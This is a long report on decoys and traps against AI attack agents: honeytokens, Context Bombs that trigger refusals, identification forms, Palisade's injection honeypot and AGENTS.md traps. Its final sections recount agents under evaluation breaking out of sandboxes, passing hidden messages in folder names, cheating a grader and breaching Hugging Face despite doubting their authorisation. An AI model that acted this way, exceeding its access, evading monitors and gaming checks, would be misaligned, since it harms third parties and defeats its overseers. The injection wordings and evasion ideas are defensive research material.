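If a real difference remains, the agents' tools could explain some of it. A warning gives an agent a reason to check whether a password is real, and an agent in a cloud account can do so, unlike a model filling in a questionnaire. These checks take time and steps, so a warned agent could achieve less even if it never correctly identified a decoy.

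The stakes also differed. Honeyquest did not penalize marking a trap, whereas the prompt in Tracebit's July follow-up asked for stealth, which gives an agent a reason to treat detection as a failure. The threshold for taking bait implies that a warning should have more effect on an agent that has something to lose.

A warning might also change the agent's goal. If an operator tells an agent "there may be decoys here", the agent can read this as a fact about the network or as a hint to be careful. The red-teamers who hunted for deception in effect took on a second task. An AI agent might do the same, or might decide that avoiding decoys matters more than reaching the target.

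Three wordings of the warning would help to separate these explanations:

- "Some of the passwords in this account are fake" gives the agent information only.
- "Using a fake password will end your session" adds a cost.
- "Do not use any password that you suspect is fake" adds an instruction.

Researchers would need to test each version with the same model, harness and decoys, and include a control group that receives no warning. They should record how often agents touch decoys and how often agents reach real targets. If only the third wording helps, the warning works by changing the agent's instructions, so a defender who merely spreads doubt should expect little benefit.

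One of Tracebit's October experiments suggests that information alone can change agents' behaviour. The company planted a false security report that labelled real targets as canaries, but did not change the agents' instructions. Four models that had reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs then did so in only 2 of 40. However, a document that names particular targets is much stronger than a general warning, and the agents may already have had a reason to avoid canaries.

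The warning's location matters in practice because, as Cox points out, defenders don't write the attacker's prompt. They can only leave information in the network and hope the agent treats it as true. OpenAI has recommended a similar approach. In remarks at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Tracebit, the company argued that honeytokens slow an attacking agent because it has to account for the possibility that a stolen password will raise an alarm.

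### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defender who cannot change an agent's instructions can still control which machine answers its requests. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys to decide when to move an attacker from a real web application to an isolated copy. Roh, Ryu and colleagues point out that most decoys leave the real target within reach. For example, AgentTrap, an earlier system that puts decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website, only reduced attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%.

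Before any attack, a defending AI agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. A second agent designs fake pages, passwords and keys to suit the application. Planning costs a little over $2 per application and takes roughly 7 to 16 minutes.

During an attack, a fixed program called a router classifies each visitor as normal, a suspect or a confirmed attacker. Every visitor starts as normal and becomes a suspect after sending something that looks like an attack or requesting many pages that don't exist. A visitor who touches a decoy or attacks one of the places on the first agent's list becomes a confirmed attacker. From then on, the router sends all of that visitor's new requests to the copy, which contains a fake secret. A successful attack on the copy doesn't harm the real application.

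Roh and colleagues tested this on applications with known, real vulnerabilities, without telling the defending agents what they were. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how many tasks each attacker succeeded on, with one run per task.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application, no defence | Real application, with the defence | Copy, with the defence |
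|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | no count |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the first set of tasks were missing or invalid, mostly because ARTEX used a web tool the rules did not allow. None of the runs that took place compromised the real application. The new tasks are the better test because Roh and colleagues developed the defence using the first 40, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker.

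ARTEX's attacks continued to work against the copy. The defence had redirected ARTEX there without making the real application any safer, so its success depended on identifying ARTEX early. On the first set of tasks, the router usually identified ARTEX within half a minute, after a median of six requests. In two of the 31 valid runs, ARTEX had already sent several attacks to the real application by then, but none of them happened to work.

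It is harder to tell how much the decoys contributed. Contact with a decoy confirmed the attacker in 23 of ARTEX's 51 valid runs. In the other 28, the router reacted to an attack on a place the first agent had predicted. An ordinary filter might also have blocked those attacks. Roh and colleagues did not test a version that returned an error to confirmed attackers, so they can't show that moving an attacker is better than blocking it. Ghifiardi's study did include a comparison with an ordinary fix, and the fix accounted for all the prevention.

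The decoys did help when the defender had guessed wrong about where the weakness was. The first agent's list included the vulnerable code in only 22 of its 39 plans for the first set of tasks. Fifteen of the applications that ARTEX had broken into without the defence also had a valid defended run. The list missed the weakness in six of these, but ARTEX compromised none of the six, because it touched a decoy or attacked another listed place first. Ghifiardi's experiment had no cases like these, in which a weakness stays open and an alarm comes before the attacker finds it. The result still depended on ARTEX searching widely, because an attacker that went straight to the weakness would have reached the real application.

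Both attackers were instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 never reported a fake secret as real in 80 runs, including runs with a more elaborate version of the defence, while ARTEX did so in 30 of 110 valid runs. In one of those 30, ARTEX concluded from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, then reported a fake key from the same file as genuine. This resembles the recognition–action gap, although ARTEX may have judged the two items separately. The attackers differed in model, harness and instructions, so it is unclear which of these made Claude Opus 4.8 more careful.

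An attacker that expects this defence could try to avoid it. Routing was easy in the experiment because all of the attacker's requests arrived through one dedicated channel. On the open internet, an intruder could change its address and start again as a normal visitor. In seven runs, an attacker that could run its own code was able to see names that distinguished the copy from the real application.

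Roh and colleagues also ran a harmless program that followed links through the defended applications as a visitor might. The router never classed it as a confirmed attacker in 117 runs, but the program did not log in, search or upload anything, and it was not an AI agent with a task to finish. The router cannot return a visitor from the copy to the real application, so an honest agent that tried a fake key, as Ghifiardi's did, would keep working in the copy, and none of its changes would reach the real records.

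## Experiments with traps that act on how an agent reads and writes

A fake key on a debug page could tempt a person as easily as an AI agent. Other traps depend on things that language models do and people mostly don't, such as reading characters that a screen doesn't display or refusing to continue after encountering a forbidden topic. Some of these traps reveal that the visitor is an AI system, or which model it runs. Others slow the agent down or stop it.

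### Early traps for language models

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, described an early collection of these traps, which they tested on models from 2024. They designed the traps around seven weaknesses:

- Models favour what appeared often in their training data, such as famous security flaws and accounts called "admin".
- They tend to accept text they find on a target as true.
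- They lose track of important facts among large amounts of irrelevant text.
- They follow one lead to its end before trying another.
- They sometimes invent facts.
- They misread unusual characters.
- Their safety training makes them refuse some requests.

Some of the traps were very simple. One was a planted note saying that a machine had no vulnerabilities, which could lead a model to report that it had found none. Another was a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names. PentestGPT, an attack tool built on a language model, consistently followed the chain to the bottom in 20 trials. A third trap used three files in a loop, each directing the reader to the next for a password. GPT-4o recognised the loop but kept going round it to "double check", and PentestGPT began inventing passwords after eight rounds.

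One kind of honeytoken shows whether a person or a language model has read it. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, includes characters that most programs don't display but a model still reads. A person who opens a file might see a web address ending in "page_for", while a model reads "page_for_LLM". A visit to the longer address suggests that a model read the file. Models can also read some characters as normal text even though they look odd to people.

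To test this, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues hid such characters in a password. A person copied the password from a text editor, and four models wrote out the password as they had read it. Any difference between the person's copy and a model's version counted as a detection. Results varied by character, but some characters worked on every model. The method depends on the model retyping the password. An agent that uses a command to pass the file straight to a login program would send the original characters, as any script would.

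### Eleven practice machines

Before testing whole attacks, the team measured how often each trap worked once an agent had read it. They inserted 249 messages into 17 kinds of text, such as configuration files and login banners, and gave these texts to three attack tools running on four models. On average, the traps worked 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. A piece of false information counted as a success once it entered the tool's running notes, even if the attack could have continued, so the figures reflect what the tools accepted as true more than how often an attack would fail.

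The team then ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o against each of 11 practice machines, three times with ten traps on the machine and three times with none. The tool broke in during 19 of the 33 runs without traps and none of the 33 with them. It never broke into four of the machines even without traps, so the runs are evidence of protection for only seven, although Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe all 11 as protected. The result for those seven is still strong, but it covers only one tool and one model.

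The researchers also tested attackers that expected traps. When a prompt described the traps to GPT-4o and told it to avoid them, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%. But the model also rejected 94% of harmless text, which would leave it with almost nothing to attack. Claude Sonnet 3.5 handled the same warning better, falling for 15% of the traps and rejecting 44% of harmless text. The researchers argue that an attacker has to trust something, so it will eventually fall for some traps. That argument weakens as models get better at telling planted text from ordinary text.

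Attack agents have improved much since then. PentestGPT typically needed a person to run the commands it suggested and paste in the results. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 could work alone, and it gained administrator access in 93% of Cox's trap-free runs in Tracebit's cloud account. The older models also struggled badly with clutter. In the 2025 study, adding about 60 irrelevant tasks to PentestGPT's list cut the rate at which it chose the obvious best task from 100% to around 20%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the cloud account was not full of deliberate distractions, but Cox observes that current agents "don't stay distracted for long".

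Long false trails can still keep some agents occupied. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes a 2026 run in which GLM-5.3 went through 825 pages from a decoy service that kept returning the same six fragments. The model had recognised that the supply of pages was effectively endless but, like GPT-4o in the loop of files, it did not escape.

### A Shibboleth trap, step by step

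Pasquini and colleagues call their traps for identifying an agent's model and harness Shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word revealed where a speaker came from. One trap imitates a server that holds access keys for electrical substations. It uses MCP, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside services, and works as follows:

1. The agent tries to connect. The server requires the name of the model that will handle its requests, and refuses placeholders and the names of retired models. It never gives an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.
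2. The agent asks for a substation's keys. The server replies that it first needs a written record of the change, consisting of an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the work.
3. The agent writes these texts, and the server releases fake keys.
4. Afterwards, the defender's software looks for the first believable model name the agent gave. If there isn't one, the software compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

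To compare writing, the software counts sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to rarer ones. It averages the results over everything the agent wrote, then picks the known model with the most similar average. The defender can add a new model by running a few sample attacks, without retraining the software.

On this trap and a similar one, the combined method identified the correct model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs. This held even for attack tasks or harnesses missing from the writing samples. Most of the accuracy came from agents giving their own names, which alone identified the model in 88% to 90% of runs. Writing style alone did so in 36% to 54%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

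Agents often gave false names first. In one run, Grok 4.6 first called itself GPT-4o, gave its true name about three minutes later, and went on to make 123 connection attempts under 69 different strings. The software therefore ignores a list of commonly borrowed names, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which 13 of the 15 models used at some point. The list will need updating as models learn newer names.

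The accuracy figures also apply only when the intruder runs one of the 15 candidate models. An agent running another model might still name that model truthfully, but if it didn't, the style comparison would pick the candidate with the most similar writing. The candidates included few of the strongest commercial models, because most of those refused to carry out the attacks.

### How timing reveals the harness

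A harness affects what an agent writes less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues built another trap to identify the harness from technical habits. The trap imitates a system for updating a group of servers, and its log appears to leak three passwords and access tokens.

Some harnesses hide parts of anything that looks like a password before the model reads it. Hermes Agent keeps only the first six and last four characters of certain tokens, while Claude Code hides nothing. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened token, the trap's operator can identify the harness from the way the token was shortened.

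The trap also delays its answer to one request by 150 seconds. Some harnesses cancel a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. The third check is whether several requests arrive at once or one after another.

The trap identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the evidence fitted only one harness, and the answer was correct every time. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker signs that the model could also have produced, such as by setting its own time limit. The researchers wrote the rules before the test, which makes the result more convincing. However, Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran on Claude Code, so the test couldn't fully separate the effects of that harness from those of the model.

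### Agents told to give a false name

An attacker can easily tell an agent to lie about its model. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to do this and gave them a false name to use. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the rest. The accuracy of identifying models by the names they gave fell from 95% to 8%, but the accuracy of identifying them by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

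The combined method still failed because it accepted the false names. The researchers then changed it to accept a name only if they had writing samples from that model, which raised its accuracy from 8% to 79%. This worked because all three false names belonged to models without samples. An attacker could defeat the new rule by using the name of a model that the defender has samples for, so it would be safer to check every name against the writing.

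The 77% may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. It comes from one kind of attack, and style alone reached only 54% on the same trap in the main experiment. The agents weren't told to disguise their writing. An attacker could have a second model rewrite each text, which the study didn't test.

### Why the trap doesn't need prompt injection

Earlier honeypots, including the one Palisade Research put online in 2024, used prompt injection to make agents reveal themselves. This requires the agent to obey an instruction from the target. A Shibboleth trap leaves the agent's task unchanged. The service presents a form, and to an agent trying to get the keys, filling it in looks like part of the job.

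Pasquini and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same fake service. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the required field, but in none of 30 runs with a published prompt injection that requested the name. They often responded to the injection with a blank or false answer.

The injection also revealed the honeypot. In the 21 injection runs suitable for this comparison, every agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of it. They kept attacking but told their operator, who could then avoid that machine or prepare the next agent for it. No agent treated the required field as hostile during the attack, though two of nine mentioned it when the researchers asked afterwards whether the machine was a decoy.

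The researchers used only one injection and didn't tune it, so a better one might have done well. They acknowledge that the line between a required field and a prompt injection is blurred, and suspect that an injection tuned for this purpose would look much like their form. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already found that adding prompt injection to their traps usually made the traps less effective, often because the model noticed the manipulation.

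### What a defender gains from knowing the model

Identifying an agent's model doesn't show that the agent is hostile, because an honest agent running the same model would fill in the form in much the same way. It could still help sort alerts. If a company runs only one model and the trap identifies a different one, the visitor probably isn't one of the company's own agents. But this check would miss an intruder using the same model as the company. And if the trap identifies models with 90% accuracy, about 100 of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example would still appear to come from outsiders.

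Traps that run code on the attacker's machine could gather stronger evidence. But Pasquini and colleagues consider them unsuitable for general use because they can amount to "hacking back", or breaking into the attacker's computer, which may be illegal even for the victim of an attack.

### Text that makes a model refuse

Tracebit's first Context Bombs, from July 2026, were short strings meant to stop an attack by triggering the attacking model's safety rules. Cox describes hiding one in a decoy secret, so that reading it alerts the defender and may make the agent refuse to continue. References to dangerous biological topics worked best on the leading Western models, while references to politically sensitive subjects in China worked best on Chinese models hosted by Chinese providers.

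A string that makes a model refuse when sent alone often fails during an attack, after the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore screened candidate strings on agents doing routine work in a small simulated account, then tried the best ones in full attacks. Strings that mentioned a forbidden topic were often more effective when they also included a prompt injection.

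The full test covered 152 runs by five models in the account with ten possible attack routes.

| Model | Outcome | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack route completed | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack route completed | 80% | 22% |

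Across all five models, the share of runs that gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Whenever an agent completed an attack route despite the string, the decoy had raised an alert.

The comparison runs contained no decoys, so the test can't separate the string's effect from the effect of the decoy that held it. The decoy alone probably did little, because in Tracebit's October tests, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs in an account that contained ordinary canaries.

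A company's own agents can also read the strings. Tracebit screened the strings on agents doing routine tasks, so they can affect agents doing honest work too. Cox recommends choosing strings that affect other companies' models and placing them where an honest agent has no reason to look. Strings chosen this way give little protection against an intruder running the same model as the company. If an honest agent reads one anyway, its job halts and the company gets a false alarm.

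In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) objects that the method works only on models with safety rules, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports a new string that does not rely on the model refusing. It stopped both the ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B and versions whose refusals had been removed.

Across 82 attacks, the versions with refusals removed gained administrator access 2.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original. Removing refusals apparently made this model a worse attacker, but the percentages imply only about one success in 43 runs and eight in 39, all from a single small model. A more careful method of removing refusals might also weaken the model less.

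Attackers could also keep the safety rules and filter out the strings. A commenter on Schneier's post expected attackers to notice the halted runs, read their logs and add such a filter. Tracebit has published its strings, which makes a filter easier to write. It found that strings in base64, a simple way of encoding text, still stopped models in about 90% of cases because the models decoded them, but a filter could decode them too. Attackers will find it harder to stop planted text from influencing a model at all than to filter out these strings.

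### Slowing an agent and stopping it

In October 2026, Tracebit extended the name Context Bomb to nine traps that mostly waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets. One is designed instead to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions. Tracebit tested the traps separately and together in 773 runs with seven models, giving each agent two hours. Unlike in July, it excluded runs that ended in a refusal, so the results show the effect of deception.

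One trap gives the agent encrypted material that takes considerable work to crack. It raised the average time GLM-5.3 took to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs, as it did without the trap. The trap therefore helps only if someone acts on the alert during the extra 27 minutes.

Average delays can be misleading because they leave out runs that never reached an objective. With another trap, GPT-5.6 Cyber failed in six of ten runs, so its average covers only the other four. Tracebit therefore also counted how many runs reached an objective within five minutes. Agents did so in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries and in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps.

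By the end of the two hours, 13 of those 70 runs had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models failed in all 40 of their runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of ten, Claude Opus in three and GLM-5.3 in two. Astra's runs averaged 81 minutes instead of 9, so the traps slowed it but usually didn't stop it.

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports a cut in attack success of up to 91%. This is the drop in the average number of objectives achieved per run, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs with any success fell by 81%, from 99% to 19%. The second measure matters more to a company that a single stolen database could seriously harm.

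The traps also raised the model cost per objective reached 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. Most of the increase came from agents reaching fewer objectives, since the cost of a run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold. Even $31 would hardly deter anyone who wanted valuable data. Tracebit considers stopping attackers more important than wasting their money, because some have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once.

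### The fake security report

The false security report that labelled real targets as canaries was the clearest case of a trap stopping agents. It cut four models' successes from 39 of 40 runs to 2. Some agents believed its warnings and gave up early on real weaknesses. The report relied on the reputation of ordinary canaries to protect real assets, much like the fake honeypots that Rowe and colleagues proposed for human hackers.

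The report had a different effect on the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. Tracebit notes that Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit doesn't explain why, but the report names real targets, so an agent that doubts the labels could use it to find them. An experimenter could test this by leaving some real targets out of the report and seeing whether Astra attacked the listed ones first.

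The report could also mislead defenders. An employee or a company's own security agent might read it and leave a real weakness unfixed because they believe it belongs to a decoy. Marking the report as fake in a record that only the security team can read would reduce this risk, as long as an intruder can't access that record.

Tracebit expects its research to enter models' training data soon, and has already found that more capable models are harder to deceive. The fake report may lose its effect sooner than a canary, because the report works only if the agent believes it.

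## Observations from decoys on the open internet and in public projects

The owner of a decoy on the open internet has to work out whether each visitor is a script, a person or an AI agent. In a test network, researchers know which visitors are agents because they launched them.

### Palisade Research's fake servers

In late 2024, Palisade Research put fake servers online to find out how often AI agents attack ordinary machines. The servers ran a modified version of Cowrie, a program that imitates a machine accepting remote logins, at ten internet addresses in several countries (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). To attract attackers, the group chose some domain names that hinted at government defence work and made sure the servers appeared on Shodan and Censys, search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

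Each server had prompt injections in its login banner, its files and the output of common commands. The banner carried a message from "Sam" to "LLM" asking it to type a made-up command, "cat8193", before starting its task. Another injection worked in steps:

1. The visitor runs a command that shows the system version. The output also mentions a secret command that must include the first US president's name.
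2. A visitor that understands the text types "cat8193 /Washington".
3. The reply asks for a poem about the visitor's original purpose and goals, in the hope that an agent will reveal its operator's instructions.

The team based the order of the steps on earlier tests with an agent built on GPT-4o. Injections worded as an important message worked better than the familiar "ignore previous instructions", but they worked less well when they asked for the agent's instructions, so the team asked for something harmless first.

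A script that runs fixed commands will not answer a question about presidents, but a curious person might, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Most of the scripted bots that attacked the servers also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so a visitor must both answer the question and reply within that time to be identified as an agent.

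In about three months, the servers logged 8,130,731 interactions, and eight visits passed the injection test. Reworr and Volkov describe two of them. In one, the visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the injection, but did not reveal its instructions. In the other, the visitor often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person who chose to play along.

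The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), showed 10,832,565 interactions in February 2025 but still only eight possible agents, so about 2.7 million more interactions had added none. Only one of the eight had also passed the timing test. Six came from two neighbouring internet addresses, so the eight detections may represent as few as three attackers.

The timing test is also likely to become less reliable. Palisade set the limit using agents built on one 2024 model, and the fast visitor described in the paper was right at that limit. A model that reasons at length before each command would take longer and look like a person. An attacker could also add pauses, though this would slow an attack on thousands of machines. Some of the seven slower visitors may therefore have been agents.

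### What one in a million means

Eight detections in 8.1 million interactions is about one in a million. At that rate, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms, as in the earlier false-alarm calculation. If a test caught all eight agents and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 other interactions, it would produce about 81 false alarms, and only 9% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

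Palisade's injection test may be that accurate for scripts, which are very unlikely to type "Washington" after a made-up command by chance. False positives from people are a bigger problem, because just eight visits from curious people among eight million interactions would account for every detection.

The test could also have missed agents that did not follow the injections, as happened in Pasquini and colleagues' later experiment, because Palisade would have counted them as ordinary bots. If only one in ten AI visitors had followed the injections, the eight detections would imply about 80 agents, or ten per million interactions.

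Neither rate measures the share of attackers that were AI agents, because the dashboard counts interactions. A single internet address accounted for 156,368 of them. A script can connect to the same server all day, while an agent might try a few commands and leave. Reworr and Volkov also acknowledge that more sophisticated attackers may concentrate on better-protected targets than these servers. The figures predate the September 2025 campaign that used Claude Code and the release of ARTEX, so they are a poor guide to how common AI intruders were by late 2026.

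### Traps in instruction files

Palisade's injections appeared on a machine the agent was attacking, so the agent had good reason to distrust them. Two Linux projects have instead put traps where coding agents expect to find instructions, in AGENTS.md, a file that many software projects use to tell agents how to work on their code. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how NetworkManager, which manages network connections, and systemd, which starts and supervises background services, used this file to find AI-written contributions that nobody had reviewed.

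At NetworkManager, the maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer added a rule that any bot writing to the project must include the word "biblioklept", a rare term for a book thief. The rule covers descriptions of code changes and replies to reviewers, and automated checks search submissions for the word. At systemd, an agent that changes any source file must add a line to the top of the project's README, its introductory document. The line tells the contributor to delete it after reviewing the changes, so if it is still there when the contribution arrives, probably nobody reviewed the changes.

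NetworkManager's word shows that a machine wrote the text, even if a person has carefully checked the code. The systemd line catches people who submit an agent's work without reviewing it, so someone who reads the work and deletes the line will pass. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a person who reads the text before submitting it to NetworkManager will probably notice the odd word and remove it.

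Neither trap involves a fake asset, but as with a good honeytoken, people rarely set either one off by accident. The main exception is someone writing about the trap itself. For example, a contributor who proposed changing NetworkManager's rule would have to mention the word.

Churchill argues that a bot has no good option, because it must either label itself or break the project's rules. But an agent that ignores AGENTS.md adds no label, so the maintainers don't find out that it broke the rules. The file is public, so contributors can read the instructions. They can tell the agent to ignore the file, use a harness that never loads it, or remove the word automatically before submitting. An agent could also delete the systemd line itself.

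The traps may still catch the people who concern maintainers most, those who submit an agent's work without reading it, because people who put so little effort into a contribution may not bother to remove a label. Churchill gives no figures for contributions caught or traps evaded, so the catch rate is unknown. Churchill also bases the claim that agents reliably follow these files on how the files normally work, not on a test of these two rules.

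Pasquini and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for this. Their agents readily named their models on a required form, but not in response to a prompt injection. A rule in AGENTS.md is more like the form than the injection, because following it is part of contributing to the project. An experimenter could test this by putting the same request in AGENTS.md for some agents and in an ordinary text file for others.

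The projects rely on agents following instruction files, which attackers can exploit too. A hostile project could use its AGENTS.md to tell a visiting agent to leak a key or run a harmful program. Churchill therefore advises companies to treat instruction files from other people's projects as untrusted, and to enforce an agent's permissions in software that the file cannot change. Churchill also asks them to leave the maintainers' traps in place. Companies can do both if their agents still follow harmless requests, but an agent trained to ignore all instructions from strangers would evade both traps.

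### Planted keys and a script that looked like an agent

An attacker can also appear to be an AI system without being one. In late August 2026, the blogger hrbrmstr and Glenn Thorpe were running a small group of honeypots, with fake AWS keys from Tracebit in configuration files that anyone could download. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that machines on Google's cloud took 52 or 53 sets of keys over six days (the post gives both numbers).

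On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of decoy keys. Within ten seconds it was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides access to AI models. It made 19 calls to the cheapest model Amazon sells, and AWS refused them all. The thief may have wanted to use the model, look for other access, or check that the keys worked before selling them.

The visitor showed many signs that people might associate with an AI agent. It identified itself as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and GrokBot, the names of programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. It searched for the configuration files of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Aider, and within seconds it used what it found.

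hrbrmstr nevertheless concluded that the thefts came from one script. Each run worked through a list of file names while switching between dozens or hundreds of false identities. The false names were meant to get past filters that admit well-known crawlers, and to make one scan look like many different visitors. A defender could have exposed them by checking whether the requests came from the AI companies' own internet addresses.

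Palisade's timing test would have shown only that this visitor was a machine. The defender would have needed something like the question about the president to find out whether a language model was choosing the commands. Even that question could miss an AI agent's involvement, because an agent can write a script and leave it to do the stealing. Whether a script or a language model sent the commands affects any count of AI attacks, though it makes little difference to a company whose key was stolen. It also affects the choice of trap, since a Context Bomb does nothing to a script that never interprets the text.

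The thefts also show why an alarm that goes off only when a stolen key is used may miss some thieves. The script visited on 30 August, 1 September and 2 September, but hrbrmstr describes attempts to use stolen keys only on 29 August and 3 September. Some of the attempts on 3 September came from Amazon machines that had not taken the keys. hrbrmstr attributes these attempts to another operator, whose machines made 34 calls in one second. Giving each visitor a different key would still let defenders trace such calls to the original theft.

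Unlike the script, an agent might have suspected that these keys were decoys. The keys passed a basic identity check, which made them look genuine, but a policy blocked everything else. AWS's refusal messages included the policy's name, which ended in "DenyAll". A script that only checks whether a call succeeded would ignore the name, but an agent might notice it. The alert would already have gone off, but the agent could still warn its operator or other agents. A less revealing policy name would reduce this risk.

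### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's technical report traces the attack to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but many could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

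Agents started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May, while OpenAI was training them. In the first message, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. By the end of May, the agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and unknowingly erased their message board. Within days, the agents found another route to the internet and started a new board, this time hiding messages in folder names.

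The agents were mostly looking for answers to their test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their passwords, then began running commands on those servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers, gained administrator-level access to connected systems and downloaded four private source code repositories.

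Some agents recognised that they might be going beyond their task. One wrote that using a leaked key against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then added "Yet goal solution." This resembles the recognition–action gap, but the agent doubted whether it had permission, and there was no decoy to recognise.

### What the defenders could not see in time

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue.

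Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control and created an unauthorised account. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

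OpenAI therefore received alerts but did not recognise the pattern behind them. The pattern was probably harder to see because many sandboxes shared the same Artifactory credential, so its use did not reveal which agent was responsible.

The agents also worked faster than the people investigating them. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from an OpenAI password store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and linked the two incidents.

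Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort through security signals, and that several signals together revealed the attack. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. At that point the company didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it.

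*Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face describes the successful route as hidden among thousands of failed attempts. The company's software had detected a problem but ranked the alert too low to wake the on-call team. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the company stresses how quickly agents can replace a failed approach with a new one. Each failure leaves more evidence for defenders to sort through.

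### Whether decoys would have helped

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a decoy in place at either company during the attack. The alerts they describe came from other kinds of monitoring. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the protections it was adding after the attack. Hugging Face refers to "decoy activity", but apparently means misleading actions by the attacker.

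SC Media (2026) reported that Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI discussed the incident at the Black Hat conference in August. In the talk, OpenAI recommended honeytokens to make attacking agents hesitate. CounterCraft, a decoy vendor, summarises the reasoning as a need to speed up defence and slow down attack. The advice was also meant for other organisations. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Dalton expected attackers to start deploying groups of agents like these on purpose.

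The incident gives little reason to think that doubt would have slowed these agents. They rarely gave up on a task, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they feared an investigation, so by the threshold for taking bait they had little reason to avoid a suspicious password. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, so they might have avoided a password if they thought using it would lower their score. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

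The case for decoys as alarms is stronger, because the agents collected and tested credentials throughout the attack. Cox goes through 11 stages of the incident and suggests a Tracebit decoy for each. One is a different fake key in every container (an isolated environment for running a program), so that use of a key would show which container the agents had broken into. Cox acknowledges Tracebit's interest as the vendor. The exercise shows where decoys could have gone, but not whether the agents would have touched them.

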